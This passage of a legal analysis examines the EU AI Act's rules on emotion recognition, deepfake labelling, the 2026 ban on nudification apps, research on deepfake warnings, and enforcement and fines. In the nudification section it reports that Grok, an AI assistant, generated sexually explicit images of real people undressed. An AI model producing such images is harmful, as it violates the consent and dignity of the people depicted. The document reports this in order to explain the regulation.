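The GDPR is the shop's biggest problem. The shop would probably argue that it has a legitimate interest in knowing what customers think of its prices, and would then have to weigh that interest against the customers' rights. A shop that reads every face to test its prices has a weaker case than Budapest Bank, which at least wanted to help dissatisfied callers.

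The ban also creates a practical difficulty, because a camera pointed at the till records both the cashier and the customer, and the shop has to make sure that the software analyses only the customer.

The last row is marked "not yet" because accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements that the European Union postponed to 2 December 2027. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies had supported simpler implementation but warned that it must not lower the protection of fundamental rights, according to *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

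The bans have applied since February 2025 and the notice duty since August 2026, and the GDPR applies throughout. The AI Act's rules on whether emotion recognition software works do not apply until December 2027. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this software mainly because they doubted that it works.

The high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, the sale of a single unit before that date exempts later units of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but shops have no such deadline. The notice requirement has no exemption for older systems. The AI Act could therefore require little more than a sign at the door from a shop that buys a mood-reading camera in 2029, if the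 model first went on sale in 2027 and has not changed significantly since.

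## Labels on deepfakes

Draft Article 52(3) required people who used AI professionally to disclose that a convincing fake image, recording or video was artificial. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius struggled to identify the harm the Commission wanted to prevent, and none of the four possibilities they considered fitted the duty well.

### Looking for the harm

A deepfake can harm the person it depicts, for example by showing them saying something they never said. A label mostly helps the audience and meets only part of the victim's needs. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the law already gives people some protection against the use of their likeness. The labelling duty also covered deepfakes of non-human subjects, which have no interest in their likeness to protect.

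A company might mislead its customers with a fake picture. EU consumer law already bans misleading commercial practices, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this ban would cover most such cases. If professional deepfakes needed further restrictions, the two would have preferred to leave these to consumer protection authorities rather than product safety regulators.

People can also mistake detail that software has guessed for detail that a camera recorded. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph has to infer what is missing, so a sharpened number plate may show a digit that the camera never captured. Such mistakes could be dangerous, but the draft placed the labelling duty on the user, who may not know which parts of the picture are synthetic, rather than on the software company, which is much better placed to know. The final Act makes providers mark AI output, but it exempts tools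 that assist with standard editing, which may include sharpening. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also asked why the ordinary law of fraud was not enough to deal with users who deliberately fake evidence to dispute a parking ticket.

The remaining possible justification for the duty to label deepfakes was a "right to reality" based on fundamental rights. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found this reasonable for fake news about important events or people, but the duty covered much more than news. It also applied one rule to every medium, which scholars of media law had warned against.

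These arguments work well against each harm separately, but they don't cover every case. A political party that publishes a fake recording of an opponent is not selling anything, so consumer law does not help, and the party may not be committing fraud either. The opponent might be able to sue, though probably not before the election. If the party added a label, voters would learn that the recording was fake when they heard it.

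In its 2026 guidelines, the European Commission says Article 50 is meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and to protect trust in information. This purpose is closest to the right to reality, and it is too broad in the same way.

### The boardroom picture

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrate that problem with a business that uses an AI image generator to create a bland boardroom scene for its marketing. Stock photos rarely show the real business, and a generated image may be cheaper and more suitable. They doubt that requiring a label in this case is reasonable.

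The final Act requires a label only on deepfakes, which must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". The European Commission divides the definition into four criteria, all of which the content must meet. If an accounting firm generates a picture of six people in suits around a table, and neither the people nor the room exist, the picture probably doesn't need a label.

| Criterion | The Commission's reading | The boardroom picture |
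|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | A high level of similarity to the subject | Met, if boardrooms in general can be the subject |
| "Existing" | The subject exists, could plausibly exist or could have existed | Met |
| Persons, objects, places, entities or events | Includes realistic AI-generated people and scenes of professional services | Met |
| False appearance of being authentic or truthful | Depends on the context and the audience, and requires no intention to deceive | Probably met |

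The first criterion is awkward to apply when the subject is invented. The European Commission wants the deployer to compare the content objectively with its subject, but a made-up boardroom, for example, has no original to compare it with.

The last criterion is the hardest to apply. Content is truthful if its facts are correct, and authentic if it is what it is presented as, including any involvement of real people. Under the heading "Our partners", the picture would falsely appear truthful. On a page about tax deadlines, it would not imply anything about the firm, but visitors would probably still assume that the six people exist and were photographed. The firm also cannot consider only what an average visitor would think. If children, elderly people or others with little knowledge of AI are likely to see the picture, fooling them may be enough to meet the criterion.

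The accounting firm's best argument is that nobody expects a decorative picture to be authentic. The Commission accepts similar arguments for game worlds and film backgrounds, and it lets a carmaker show a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape if the advertisement does not mislead people about the car. In the boardroom picture, though, the people are the main subject. The Commission's examples of deepfakes that need a full label include a teleshopping video with simulated customers, so the firm would be wise to label its picture fully.

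The guidelines therefore strengthen the complaint about excessive breadth. The firm could have argued from the draft's wording that its six accountants did not exist. The Commission has ruled out that argument, so the firm must assess case by case what its most easily fooled visitors might believe.

There is still a good case for the Commission's reading. A fake video of a bombing can cause panic even if the victims are invented, and an invented patient can help sell a useless medicine as well as a deepfake of a real patient can. If the duty covered only deepfakes of real people, a deployer could avoid it by slightly changing a face. Viewers cannot check whether a stranger in a video exists, and an authority would have trouble proving it.

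The Commission reads "existing" as excluding little more than dragons, flying humans and elephants driving cars. Hardly anyone would think those authentic, so on this reading the word adds almost nothing to the last criterion, that the content would falsely appear authentic. The Court of Justice could well decide that Parliament and the Council meant the word to exclude more.

The Commission does not require labels on deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, so a firm with a stock of older AI pictures has an advantage for now.

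### Art, satire and private posts

The draft exempted deepfakes altogether where this was necessary for freedom of expression or freedom of the arts and sciences. The exemption was subject to safeguards for other people's rights, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the draft did not specify the safeguards or who would apply them.

Under the final Act, the makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must also disclose their deepfakes, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. A film with an actor digitally made to look younger could presumably carry a notice at the beginning. This rule places little burden on a film and is easier to apply than a test of whether leaving out the label is "necessary" for a fundamental right.

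The final Act is stricter on other kinds of expression. A campaigner who made an earnest fake video of a minister to argue a political point could have tried to rely on the draft's exemption, but must now label the video in full. The lighter rule for satire applies only if the work is "evidently" satirical, and the European Commission reads that word narrowly. The rule covers a picture that plainly mocks a politician's decisions, but not content whose nature may be unclear to the audience. Deadpan satire may therefore need a full label, which would spoil its effect because it depends on briefly fooling people. The Commission treats a work that both informs and entertains as informative.

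People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity are exempt from the labelling duty, even if they spread them on social media. A private individual can therefore publish a convincing fake video of a minister without a label, while the accounting firm must label its fake boardroom. A broadcaster that shows the individual's video is not a deployer either, though media law may require it to add a label.

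The exemption does not cover anyone who regularly earns money from the activity, such as a professional influencer. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned that this boundary is hard to draw online, where many people build personal brands and use AI filters.

### What viewers do with a warning

A label may not be enough even when the deployer adds one. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on people who knew they were watching a deepfake.

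In the first two experiments, American participants watched a minute of footage in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit on a hidden camera to taking a bribe. They then rated whether he was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely yes). A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

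The first experiment had 175 participants. Those who received a specific warning before seeing the deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The second experiment divided 275 participants into seven groups. Some received a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and others only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Clark and Lewandowsky also tested both warnings on a real video of an actor playing Carter.

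| What participants saw | Is he guilty? | Is it a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real video, specific but false warning | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as convincing as the real video. The specific warning removed about 60% of the deepfake's effect, measured against the control group. The general warning lowered the guilt ratings almost as much, even though it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also weakened the effect of the real confession.

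The third experiment used a different story, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The 223 British participants rated whether someone had really seen her eating a burger. The average rating was 1.04 among those who saw the deepfake with a warning and 2.00 among those who saw the real video without a warning. Every group saw the confession, so the experiment could not measure how much the deepfake still influenced people who had been warned.

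Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that most participants relied on the deepfake despite the warning, including those who believed it. The averages look less alarming, because the warned groups in the first two experiments ended up less than one point above "impossible to say". Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge a problem with the set-up. Carter was fictional and participants knew almost nothing else about him, so some may have treated the video as part of the story and concluded that he was meant to be guilty.

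Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, reduced this problem by giving participants more information. In their first experiment, 1,250 people in the UK read a 399-word account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness accused a local politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content probably false clearly lowered guilt ratings, but they stayed above those of people who had seen no video. This is useful support, though not fully independent, since Clark and Lewandowsky co-wrote the paper.

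*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) offers some evidence that a debriefing can undo the effects of a deepfake. In the experiment, 443 people were shown fabricated political scandals as deepfake videos, synthetic audio or text. The videos planted false memories and in some cases reduced voting intentions by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found that the debriefing had worked, with no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. A debriefing is probably more thorough than a label, though, and fact-checks have done less well. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a politician's reputation.

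A prominent and specific warning seems to remove a good part of a deepfake's influence, but rarely all of it. Labels under the AI Act could be less effective, because Article 50(4) only requires disclosing that AI generated or manipulated the content, whereas both research teams told participants that a deepfake can show something that never happened. The accounting firm's boardroom picture could carry the same label as a fabricated confession. If viewers get used to seeing the label on harmless pictures, they may pay less attention to it where it matters, although none of these experiments tested that.

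### Banning nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone, usually a woman, into a realistic nude. Labelling the result as AI-generated does almost nothing for her. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw this weakness in using disclosure to protect the person depicted.

Parliament began to push for a ban in January 2026, after Grok, the AI assistant on X, generated images of real people undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexually explicit images at 3 million, according to Eunews (2026). The Commission was not convinced at first that a ban was needed. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, considered existing law largely sufficient, starting with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

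The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Virkkunen says that removing the images afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough".

The new provisions, which Jarovsky quotes, prohibit selling or using AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent. They also prohibit systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

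Providers cannot escape the ban by advertising another purpose. The ban also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making this material. Someone who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo for private amusement is not a deployer, so the AI Act applies only to the company behind the app and leaves the user to criminal law.

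Unlike labelling, this design does not depend on the honesty of the person making the image, and it lets authorities act against the product, as market surveillance authorities normally do.

They still have to find the company and make it stop. On the afternoon of the ban's first day, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million from the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the companies had known the date since July. The European Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

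### Who checks the labels

The draft made market surveillance authorities responsible for enforcing all these duties. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that looking for synthetic content on social networks is very different from checking products. The authorities were unlikely to have the forensic expertise, and it was unclear whether they could investigate someone who used an AI system to communicate rather than sold one. Unlike data protection authorities, they did not have to be independent of the government, which is a particular concern when an unlabelled deepfake is used to attack a minister.

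The Commission estimated that enforcing the entire draft would take 1 to 25 extra full-time staff at member state level. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered this dangerously optimistic. The larger data protection authorities had hundreds of employees but still had a reputation for inaction.

The draft also gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain to an authority or to sue. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this would remove pressure from individuals, whose complaints had led to important court rulings on data protection when regulators were reluctant to act against large technology companies. They suggested learning from the EU's timber rules, under which authorities should try to follow up substantiated concerns from campaign groups and others.

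Under Article 85 of the final Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules can complain to the relevant authority. The complainant does not have to be the victim, so a voter could report an unlabelled campaign video. Unlike the GDPR, Article 85 does not give complainants a right to take the authority to court if it does nothing. The European Commission says that people can also go directly to court over breaches of the nudification ban.

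The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has its own online complaint tool, but it can enforce the deepfake labelling duty only when the deployer is also the company that built both the system and its underlying model. If the accounting firm makes its boardroom picture with a chatbot from a company that built both, the AI Office checks whether that company marks the picture, and a national authority checks whether the firm labels it.

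Online platforms that only carry other people's deepfakes are not deployers, but the European Commission encourages them to preserve labels. A deployer can use a platform's own labelling tool if the resulting label is clear enough.

The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce the risks that their services create. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this, whether or not the fake was made with AI. The labels could cover fakes posted by private individuals whom the AI Act exempts, and a platform could add them without an authority having to identify the poster. This is probably the best available answer to anonymous deepfakes, but it does not oblige every platform to label every fake.

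Breaching any duty in Article 50, including by missing the marking deadline, carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For breaking the nudification ban, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. The draft set its highest fines, up to €30 million or 6%, for breaking a ban or the rules on data quality, with lower limits for everything else.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. An accounting firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for its unlabelled boardroom deepfake. The authority would have to consider how serious the breach was and whether the firm had acted deliberately.
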